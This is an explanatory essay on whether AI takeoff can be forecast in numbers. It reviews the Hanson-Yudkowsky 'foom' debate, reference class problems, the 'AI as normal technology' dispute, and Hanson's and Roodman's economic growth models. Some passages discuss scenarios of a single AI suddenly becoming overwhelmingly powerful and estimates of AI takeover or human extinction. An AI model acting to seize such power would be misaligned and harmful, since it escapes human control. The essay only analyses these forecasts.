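# Whether advanced AI is too unprecedented to be forecast in numbers

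## The claim and the 2008 debate it comes from

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how long takeoff will last, and its length determines how much time anyone would have to notice a problem and respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Critics of this approach, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, would rather use the amount of work it takes to make the systems safe, though that is harder to measure. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses an earlier starting point. It defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted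 by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. On that definition, much of the upheaval may be over before a takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins.

A quantitative forecast of takeoff gives a number, a range or a probability distribution. One example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The forecasting model has eight parameters and gives a median date of late 2032 for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives dates for several milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A qualitative forecast gives a direction or a kind of outcome without a figure, such as "progress will speed up".

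In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that only qualitative forecasts of advanced AI are possible. In his view, its creation would be a new kind of event, so people could not use past trends to predict how fast it would go. They could predict only that AI would become powerful quickly in human terms. He was debating Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts; "foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

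### Inside and outside views

The argument's vocabulary comes from the psychology of planning. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the textbook. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was a little below average. Fox had known all this and had still guessed about two years. The team took eight more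 years to finish the book, and no school ever used it.

The team had taken the inside view by predicting their case from its own causes and details, here the number of chapters left and the pace so far. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a prediction based on how a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Kahneman attributes the gap to the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that delay real projects but are left out of plans. Any one of them is too unlikely to plan for, but in a big project something like this nearly always happens, and the record of other teams already includes it. Kahneman writes that the close match between forecast and result was a fluke, and that an outside view supplies a baseline that the forecaster should then adjust. The outside view also works only if the reference class is well chosen, and much of the later debate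 is about that choice.

Psychologists call this kind of optimism about one's own projects the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will. Their subjects thought about the plan rather than relevant past experience, and when they did recall past delays, they explained them away. Yudkowsky accepted all of this. In the post *Planning Fallacy*, he told readers to ask how long similar projects had taken and to ignore what seemed special about their own. He warned that the answer would sound hideously long, but wrote, "This answer is true. Deal with it." His objection to the outside view is about where it applies.

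### From a mailing list to the debate

Yudkowsky's disagreement with Hanson began three years before the debate. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a thread on a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2005) passed on a review of Kahneman's work and suggested that people may overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will yield an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations have taken. Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view of when it would arrive. An outside view needs data that are close to independent draws from a single distribution, like repeated tosses of one coin. He wrote that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed".

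Hanson still proposed a reference class, consisting of past cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it. One could then count how often the event happened and how long it took. Yudkowsky objected that if a forecaster invents a class after forming the question, the answer he hopes for will shape which cases he includes. He asked why one shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead. He said a real outside view is what an expert can report about the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. Hanson answered that one can run a statistical analysis on any set of cases, and that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

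The case of Kahneman's textbook partly supports each of them. The reference class was obvious, as Yudkowsky said. But the data were one man's recollection of several teams, far from repeated coin tosses, and they still gave a better forecast than the plan did. Yudkowsky's statistical standard would have ruled out this forecast, which he counted as a success, so his case depends on requiring an obvious reference class.

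In June 2008 Hanson followed his own advice in *Outside View of Singularity*. He projected the next great change in the economy from a short series of earlier jumps in its growth rate, and warned readers to expect excuses for why this one would be an exception. Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato argues that because waking follows sleep, life must follow death, and he accuses anyone who points out a difference of special pleading, like a software manager who insists that this project will be on time. The other speaker, Phaecrinon, asks why life should resemble sleep rather than a candle, which burns out and does not relight. Phaecrinon argues that people with rival reference classes cannot settle their dispute, while people who disagree about the internal process can at least test their claims. But Phaecrinon admits that reasoning about a poorly understood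 process is so uncertain that only extremely lopsided support justifies even a tentative conclusion. Yudkowsky gave Plato the last word, a good objection that inside views are not more accurate just because they make a dispute tidier, and that the two parties may only be "coming to agreement on folly".

In his reply, *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson said that Plato did not represent his position. He had never claimed that his outside view was the only one or that it overrode every inside view, and he thought the two were typically about equally valuable. He granted that more uncertainty makes it harder to agree on reference classes, but said it also weakens inside views, because forecasters have to guess at the parameters they don't know. He saw no general rule that inside views become relatively more useful as uncertainty grows. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something close to that rule,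 at least for one class of problems.

### "The Weak Inside View"

Yudkowsky named the class in a post of 18 November 2008, *The Weak Inside View*. The post opens with a conversation at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson had proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves. The theory treats evolution, human brains and a future AI as processes that search for better designs, some far more powerfully than others. It "had never occurred to me", Yudkowsky wrote, that his view ought to produce quantitative predictions. Trying to derive them seemed to him like something only an economist would do, which he meant as a compliment. He then divided forecasting problems into three kinds to explain why he had avoided numbers.

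Yudkowsky used the term "strong inside view" for predicting something new from parts that are each precisely predictable. Engineers could plot the course of the first moon rocket before launch, and they can verify a computer chip before manufacturing it. The rocket and the chip are unprecedented as wholes, but their parts behave as they always have, so engineers can calculate how the whole will behave.

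The outside view works better for ordinary projects, because their causes resemble those of many earlier projects, the people running them are optimists, and unforeseen trouble is common. The forecaster should assume results like those of earlier projects, without adjusting for reasons to think this one will go better.

Yudkowsky's last category was "new things under the Sun", where both the context and the underlying causes have changed. Taking an outside view then leads only to arguments about which past cases count as similar. The best anyone can do is take a weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only about issues where the support is lopsided. He thought he could say about as much as "Things should speed up here", but not "The doubling time of this exponential should be cut in half". He doubted that even a perfect reasoner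 could say in advance how long an AI would take to solve various problems, since that might depend on features of the solutions that nobody can know before finding them.

By his own account, he had years earlier extrapolated Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, to the date when hardware would match the brain. He then decided that the numbers meant little unless the AI copied the brain's own methods, felt "betrayed", and gave up numbers altogether. He conceded that the three kinds of problem were to some extent an argument he had produced after reaching the conclusion. That is a reason to check each part of the argument separately, though it does not make the argument wrong.

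One reader objected in the comments that a prediction with no date can never fail, because if nothing has happened by 2060, the forecaster can say it is still coming. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, but he still had no numbers to give and saw no merit in pretending to know when AI would begin to improve itself. Another reader answered that he had to act either way, and that someone who expected self-improving AI next year should behave very differently from someone who expected it in 2100. A third asked him to imagine spreading a million valuable tokens over the next hundred years and collecting only those he had placed on the year when AI reached some major milestone. Any way of spreading the tokens amounts to a probability distribution.

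On the day of Yudkowsky's post, Hanson listed their positions, many of which they shared. Both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, and that long-term trends were some guide to the future, but not a strong one. They differed most on the chance that a single AI, programmed by hand, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

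### The argument in steps

The plainest statement of the claim comes from Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky include in their book. According to Sotala, Yudkowsky regards the creation of AI as an unprecedented kind of event, for which "all attempts at offering precise quantitative predictions fail". Yudkowsky instead looks at the factors that made earlier processes of this sort powerful, and predicts from them that an AI will probably become more powerful "very quickly in human terms". He thinks nobody can say exactly how quickly. Sotala also reports that Yudkowsky answers the charge of thin evidence by arguing that a rough prediction needs less evidence than a prediction of a specific speed.

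The argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI changes the causes that produced past trends.
2. Past cases therefore give no reliable numbers for takeoff.
3. No theory of the parts of an AI allows anyone to calculate the numbers instead.
4. Only loose conclusions remain, and only where the support is lopsided.
5. That AI will become powerful quickly in human terms is one of those conclusions.

Steps 1 and 2 rule out the outside view, and step 3 rules out the strong inside view. Step 4 then follows only if there is no view between these two, which is not obvious. "Somewhere between a month and twenty years" is very imprecise but still a quantitative forecast, so an argument against precise numbers does not by itself rule out forecasting in numbers.

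Step 5 needs its own support, since a person could accept the first four steps and still expect a slow takeoff. It also goes further than the example in Yudkowsky's post, where he concluded only that technological progress ought to speed up if better-designed minds, running a million times faster, took over from human engineers. Progress can speed up without becoming fast. Hardly anyone would call it a takeoff if an economy went from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every ten, even though its growth would have sped up.

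Yudkowsky ended the post by asking how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth jumps didn't continue, and the next one came out too fast, too slow, or not exponential at all. Hanson replied that he thought it reasonable to assign a probability of about 1/4 to 1/2 to the series not continuing roughly as it had, so a break would be "only one or two bits of surprise". An event with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1/4 carries two. Hanson was therefore using the series as a best guess while giving it at most a 3/4 chance of continuing. He then asked Yudkowsky for the weak inside view analysis suggesting that hand-coded AI was likely within a few decades, and likely to appear as a single machine suddenly able to take over the world.

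## What makes an event unprecedented

People use "unprecedented" in at least three ways. An event may be the first of its kind, like the first moon landing. It may have causes that were absent from every earlier case. Or it may lie outside the range of past data, like the hottest day a weather station has recorded.

An event can be the first of its kind, reach a record value, or have new causes, often without doing all three. The first moon rocket had no predecessor, but it obeyed familiar physics. For decades, each new generation of computer chips outperformed every earlier one, though similar people designed them in similar ways. A record value gives some reason for caution, because a relationship that holds over the observed range may not hold beyond it. New causes give a stronger reason, because the old data then describe a different process. Knowing that an event is the first of its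 kind helps a forecaster very little, because any event can count as new or familiar depending on how broadly it is described. The first AI takeoff, for example, would also be one of many changes caused by a new technology.

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to three groups with different death rates, and a doctor can't tell from the rates alone which one to use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says the problem arises whenever we can classify a thing in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a fault in frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within a class of cases. Hájek argues that rival views have versions of the same problem, including the view that a probability is only a person's degree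 of belief. A forecaster who calls a number a personal opinion therefore still has to decide which similarities should shape that opinion. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also says the hard question is which objective considerations should constrain a degree of belief.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when someone makes many predictions at once, statistical tools can keep the problem small, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can find out which way of grouping them predicts claims best. Nobody can do this for AI takeoff, so a forecaster who prefers one class to another needs a reason that doesn't come from the frequencies. Yudkowsky thought forecasters should look to causes for that reason.

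### Extending a trend past a change in its causes

Yudkowsky's rule in *The Weak Inside View* was to be suspicious when someone extends a pattern across a change in whatever produced it. His example was the argument that Moore's law has held for sixty years and will therefore hold for another sixty, even after superintelligence arrives. He thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned this way, since Kurzweil's graphs ran well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain.

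Human engineers design computer chips, so the pace of Moore's law depends partly on how fast they think. All sixty years of data come from engineers whose neurons ran at the same speed. If much faster minds take over the work, the data will no longer describe the process that sets the pace. Extrapolating from these data would be sound if Moore's law were a basic law of physics, which would hold no matter who designed the chips.

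Yudkowsky did not object to extending the line from 2008 to 2015, when the causes would be much the same. He only called it unsafe to extend a particular trend over a particular period. The same AI could make the history of chip prices useless to a forecaster while leaving the history of the moon's orbit as useful as before. He also noted that a trend can fail even when its causes don't change. House prices, for example, had risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in how the housing market worked.

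Some arithmetic shows why he would predict a speed-up but not its size. Suppose that chips double in power every two years and that engineers' thinking takes up all of that time. Minds a million times faster would cut the doubling time to about a minute. If factories and physical tests take up half of the two years, the doubling time falls only to about one year. Progress speeds up in both cases, but the size of the speed-up depends almost entirely on how much of the work is thinking. A forecaster who could measure that share could give at least a rough number.

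However, Yudkowsky gave no way to tell how large a change in causes has to be before the rule applies. The causes of Moore's law were changing throughout those sixty years, as chip makers hired more engineers and gave them software for work they had once done by hand, and the doublings continued.

### Life, brains and industry

The origin of life fits the rule best. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky says that for about nine billion years, things were common only if they formed easily or lasted a long time. A star that burned longer than its neighbours passed nothing on to the next star. Then a molecule, or perhaps a ring of molecules that helped one another form, began to copy itself. He supposes for illustration that the chance of such a thing forming was 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. If it made ten billion copies, the chance of coming across one would rise to 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. The copying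 errors mattered more than the number of copies, because some faulty copies were better at copying themselves and became the starting point for further variations. This was the universe's first cumulative search for better designs.

No earlier trend pointed to the rise of life from the first replicator. But Yudkowsky did not claim he would have foreseen it by thinking about causes. An observer who knew only the lifeless universe might have expected the replicator to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop, and would have thought the idea of a squirrel insane. So the weak inside view would probably have failed too, even in the clearest case of changed causes. When causes change, there is reason to distrust the old trend, but that doesn't make anyone good at reasoning about the new causes.

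Yudkowsky's other great break is between evolution and human design. Evolution needs many generations to improve a lion's paws, while people can think of a gun and build it. Measurements of how fast animals acquired new weapons would have been useless for predicting how fast humans would. Hanson included the same event in his series of jumps in growth rates, placing it between the first animal brains and farming. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different forecasts.

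The Industrial Revolution is a hard case for the rule. A forecaster in 1700 who extended the growth rate of the farming era would have been badly wrong, because the economy was about to start doubling many times faster. Yet people had the same brains as before, and Yudkowsky left both farming and industry off his list of great breaks. One reader of his post cited the economist Julian Simon, who traced the revolution to the size of the population, but thought the number of people in contact with one another might matter more. On either account, an old cause had reached a new level, and a forecaster watching only for new causes would have missed the change. Yudkowsky could answer that the causes did change in a narrower sense, since engines replaced muscles. But if changes of that size count, causes change fairly often and AI is one more case in a series, which is roughly what Hanson believed.

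### Reference class tennis

Hanson rejected the contrast between surface resemblances and deep causes, arguing that whether a similarity is superficial depends on the question. In his example, a hammer and a mask may have similar textures and colours, which matters to someone choosing wall art but not to someone carrying them around. "Everything is new to us at some point", he wrote, and people make sense of new things with concepts they developed for old ones. His own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, while Yudkowsky's had not been tested in this way.

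Yudkowsky replied that one can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either by noting that it has killed other people or by knowing what its poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He added that anyone who groups farming, industry and AI together has already relied on some picture of what causes what. Hanson's defence of his grouping supports this. He said that economic growth theory applied to Yudkowsky's scenario because the scenario involved a sudden speed-up from a wider feedback channel, which is a claim about causes. The two men were arguing about which causes matter and whose account of them had been better tested.

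In 2010 taw, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong, put belief in an AI takeoff in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of zero. The record of such prophecies is a fair reason to ask for good evidence. But taw grouped beliefs by what they predict and ignored the reasons people gave for them, so a forecast based on measurements counts the same as a vision. Past failures also can't establish a probability of zero, particularly for something that would need to happen only once.

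In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson warned about excuses for taking an inside view, partly because he thought people like inside views for showing off inside knowledge. Many people, he said, had made the same kind of excuse when they claimed that the old rules no longer applied to dot-com companies. This is a good reason to be suspicious when people call a case exceptional, but they would say the same about a case that really was, so one has to look at their reasons.

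Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. Afterwards, everyone would compare AI to the origin of life if a single AI had shot ahead, to farming if the whole economy had sped up, and to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel if nothing had happened. People would therefore learn which class was right too late to use it in a forecast.

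He also expanded the test for outside views that he had set in 2005. He argued that an outside view works when the past cases differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other, and when similar forces are at work in all of them. Hanson's series does better on the first half than Yudkowsky allowed, because animal brains and steam-powered factories are so different that AI may well be no further from either. The series does less well on the second half, because it is doubtful that similar forces produced both brains and factories.

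In a comment on the post, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion, and said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He suggested comparing the concepts each side used, including how reliable and how ambiguous they had proved. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, proposed dropping the term "outside view". He had heard people use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and simply feeling that an idea was too weird. By his rough estimate, only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, but all of them benefited from its good reputation. Dropping the term helps here because it separates taw's success rate from Hanson's projection of a series, which are different methods and can fail for different reasons.

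### Using many classes at once

Reference class tennis is a serious objection to anyone who relies on a single class. Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) used many in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He was estimating how likely AI far beyond human ability is to wipe people out or take control of their resources, not how fast takeoff will go. He granted that such AI is "in a real sense unprecedented", but argued that it belongs at least loosely to several classes in which one can count catastrophes. The table gives his weighted average for each class that bears on extinction, over fifty years.

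| Reference class | What he counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Other species that died out, such as large mammals after humans arrived | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions so far (none), adjusted for the small number of cases | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects, such as car recalls and withdrawn drugs | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Critical incidents, projected up to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
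| Other suggested causes of human extinction | Estimates for asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons and others | 0.005% |

Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, his averages for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than thousandfold difference. His range for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control was much narrower, from 5% to 60%.

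The same problem arises within a single class. For inventions, he used a standard statistical correction that keeps the estimate above zero even when an event has never happened. With no extinctions in *n* cases, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Sorting the history of dangerous inventions into seven broad categories gives about 6%, while counting eighty separate inventions in the same history gives about 0.6%.

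Freitas-Groff had read Yudkowsky's post and found the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning". He argued that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or a low figure. For example, the more the arrival of AI resembles the arrival of humans among other animals, the more worried one should be. This is more useful than trading analogies, but the range still depends on which classes he thought of and how he weighted them, and some of the comparisons are weak, such as the one between car recalls and the end of humanity. He called the work rough and offered the figures as a starting point. They show that a first-time event can be forecast in numbers, though such a forecast may do little to narrow the range of possibilities.

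### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which Yudkowsky would have refused to do. Both technologies changed society enormously and are still "normal" in the paper's sense. Narayanan and Kapoor were objecting to the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that they were not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that in an ideal world the paper's title would have been simply "AI as Technology".

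Narayanan and Kapoor also give a causal reason to expect AI to affect society slowly, even if the technology itself advances quickly. A technology affects society when people deploy it, and deployment depends on turning it into products, training users, and reorganising firms and laws. Most of these limits lie outside the AI, so an AI that redesigned itself could not remove them. They call AI "normal" but do not think it is predictable. They compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have thought usefully about an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers. They also hold that there is no useful reference class for the risk of an AI catastrophe. This is consistent with expecting slow effects, because a technology may have many precedents for how fast people adopt it and none for whether it kills them.

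The AI Futures Project replied later in 2025 that AI is "a profoundly abnormal technology". Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where institutions still mostly used decades-old statistical methods. The reply cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital has to buy and install a tool that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can consult a chatbot like a colleague, without asking permission. The AI Futures Project concluded that the most eager users will determine the pace of change. It considered AI companies the most important of these users, because they face little regulation and can immediately use AI for AI research. It expected this to lead to rapid AI self-improvement within two to ten years.

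The figure for doctors shows that many have taken up AI but doesn't measure how much they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point about an earlier survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The argument about AI companies is harder for them to answer, because hospital purchasing rules don't affect how fast a company can improve its own models.

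The AI Futures Project also compared its critics to the people whom the economist Tyler Cowen, writing in early March 2020, called "base-raters". Base-raters doubted the worst forecasts for COVID-19 because the world usually doesn't change very quickly, while "growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. The growthers were right, and the example is a good warning against dismissing something because it is rare. It is weaker support for treating AI as exceptional, because the growthers used numbers to extend a trend whose cause they understood. It is also a single case, and the same reply mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, which proved unfounded.

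Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that the reply had largely failed to address their argument, because they did not think the disagreement was about self-improvement. Each side was considering a different process. Electricity is a reasonable precedent for AI when forecasting how institutions adopt new tools, but a poor one for trends in invention, because people kept doing the inventing after electricity arrived and AI may take over much of that work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* similarly objects that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for systems that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades.

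The argument continued in 2026. In May, Thompson (2026) wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the fundamental question is whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's essays that year, listed in *At a glance*, include one from June on why AI will not replace software engineers and one from August that used two case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The August essay bears directly on the AI Futures Project's forecast, but it is evidence only about that summer's agents.

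Both sides expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. If they are right, the causes of progress will also change gradually, and forecasters can watch how the trend responds and correct their numbers as they go. This matters for Yudkowsky's rule because his example jumped straight from human engineers to vastly faster minds, with nothing to observe in between.

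### The event or the forecaster

Whether an event is unprecedented depends partly on facts that hold whatever anyone believes, such as whether human thinking limits the pace of chip design. But an event with new causes at one level has old causes at a lower level. Yudkowsky made this point about the first replicator, whose atoms behaved as atoms always had. Someone who could model those atoms in enough detail could have predicted life without an earlier example, while someone who knew only how stars and rocks behave could not. Whether the first replicator could be forecast therefore depended on what the forecaster knew and could model.

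Yudkowsky argues that when the causes of an outcome change, past cases don't give reliable numbers. The strength of this argument depends on how much the forecaster knows about those causes. To know that AI will break a trend, a person has to know what produces the trend and which of those causes AI will alter. Anyone who knows that much may also have some idea of how large the causes are, which can be enough to forecast a wide range. A person who knows nothing about the causes can't tell that they are about to change, and so has no grounds for discarding the old data. The argument works best for someone who knows that an important cause will change but has no idea how much of the outcome depends on it.

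## Numbers drawn from earlier changes in economic growth

Hanson thought a forecaster could put numbers on AI takeoff without first working out everything that drives it. The world economy has sped up enormously before, and if the earlier speed-ups were of similar size, the next one might be too.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so he used estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population. That method is reasonable for most of history, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence and more output meant more people. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures, which relied on speculations from 1960, with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and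 about half a million around 750,000 BC. The series has 54 data points.

Hanson treated this history as a succession of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Each new mode starts out tiny inside the old economy but doubles much faster, so it barely affects the total until it has become a large part of it. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, his preferred formula for the total is

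(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

When *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two outputs. A larger *a* makes the changeover sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which also improved farming as it spread.

The table gives the doubling times from this fit. Hanson added the growth of the largest animal brains as the mode that came before humans, though brain size does not measure output. The last column shows industry's doubling time divided by each speed-up.

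| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 155 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson illustrated this with a new growth mode that first became noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. He hedged this heavily, and the abstract of what appears to be a later version says only that the data "weakly" suggest such a mode.

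### The forecast of a week to a month

Hanson explained the projection to a wider readership, with rounder numbers, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008). The hunter population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. If the next transition followed the same pattern, he wrote, the economy would soon double every week to a month.

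Dividing fifteen years by 60 and by 250 doesn't quite give Hanson's range. Fifteen years is about 5,500 days, so the results are 91 days and 22 days, or about three months and three weeks. Starting instead from the 6.3 years in his earlier paper gives 9 to 38 days, which does match his range. But 6.3 years was much shorter than any doubling time the world economy had shown. It is the doubling time the formula gives for the economy once industry has fully taken over from farming.

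Later growth has not moved towards that rate. The formula puts the halfway point of the changeover in 2020, when output should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years, but output took about nineteen years to double between 2000 and 2019. Applying the same two speed-ups to a nineteen-year doubling time gives a new doubling time of one to four months.

*Outside View of Singularity* also says that the transition would take "a few years at most". Hanson had noticed that each earlier transition took much less time than the economy took to double in the previous growth mode. The change to industry took a few centuries. If that means three, it took a third of a farming-era doubling time, and a third of today's fifteen-year doubling time is five years. The change to farming took a few millennia, or about 1% of the previous doubling time of a quarter of a million years, which would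 now correspond to a couple of months. In Hanson's more detailed version, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

The starting date is much less certain. By Hanson's count, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so another transition already seemed overdue. If industry doubles sixteen times, as brains did, the next transition would come around 2075. Hanson gave no reason why the number of doublings should stay the same. When he refitted his formula using only data up to 1900, industry's doubling time stayed nearly the same, at 6.4 years, but the date at which industry overtook the old economy moved from 2020 to 2060.

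### How far the answer moves

Removing any one row from Hanson's first set of figures changes little, because all three speed-ups lie between 145 and 250, but dividing history differently changes a great deal. Hanson also tried a sum of four exponentials, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. This version splits the industrial revolution into two steps, with output doubling every 58 years from about 1730 and every 15 years from about 1903. Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret and preferred the formula without it.

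Each row of the next table starts from a doubling time of fifteen years and applies a different speed-up.

| Speed-up applied | Size | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 250 times | 3 weeks |
| Farming to industry, as one step | 60 times | 3 months |
| Farming to industry, first of two steps | 15 times | 1 year |
| Farming to industry, second of two steps | 4 times | 4 years |
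| Genomes to animal brains | 15 times | 1 year |
| Hunting to farming, if hunters multiplied only in the last 100,000 years | 13 times | 14 months |

The row for genomes comes from *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, in which Hanson adds an even earlier growth mode, with genomes doubling about every half billion years. The last row is hypothetical and assumes that the human population stayed at 10,000 until 100,000 years ago, then grew to 4 million by the time farming began. Hanson's figure instead assumes steady growth over the whole two million years. The genetic study he cited could not reject steady growth, which is weaker than finding evidence for it.

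The later population figures are uncertain too. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets and describes the method behind them all as broadly "educated guess-work".

If the speed-ups are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the three in Hanson's preferred version give a 95% prediction interval of about four days to seven weeks for the next doubling time. The four in the other version give about three hours to nearly five centuries, which includes the possibility of slower growth. The precision of "a week to a month" therefore comes mostly from choosing one of two formulas that fit about equally well.

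### One accelerating curve

*A note on historical economic growth* points out that the very fast growth since the industrial revolution could be a new mode or the latest part of a continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020) treated it as a continuous acceleration in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy. His main series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. He left out earlier data partly because they were too conjectural and partly because, before people had language, innovations may have spread no faster than their inventors' descendants did.

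Roodman's basic equation makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × (output)<sup>*B*</sup>

If *B* is zero, growth is steady. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) estimates *B* at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. If one doubling takes ten years, the next three take 6.8, 4.7 and 3.2 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 32 years, so output becomes infinite by the end of that period.

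The usual explanation for such acceleration is that any number of people can use an idea at once. Roodman gives an example in which labour, capital, skills, technology and output all start at 1. If one generation's investment doubles the four inputs, output reaches 4, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it can triple every input, which raises output ninefold to 36.

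Roodman also added random shocks to the model, so it produces a range of possible histories. He had hoped this would make infinite output only a possibility, but it remained almost certain. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way.

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, which would break the laws of physics. He thinks a model like this loses accuracy outside the conditions it was fitted to, because factors that it could once leave out start to matter. For example, new ideas take time to spread, and this alone prevents an infinity. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. He therefore concludes from the model only that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might grow explosively,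 most plausibly through AI, or it might shrink. An earlier case also shows why such curves shouldn't be read literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve for population and got an infinite number of people on Friday, 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the date as a joke. Population growth has since slowed, and by 2020 its rate was about half the 1968 peak.

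Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted each observation from the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break, as Hanson's separate modes imply. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

Hanson's approach implies less warning than Roodman's. Hanson has growth staying steady until a few years before the economy is doubling every month or so. Under Roodman's approach, growth should accelerate visibly for decades, and on a smooth curve that ends in 2047, it passes 10% a year in about 2029.

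### Tested and untested ideas

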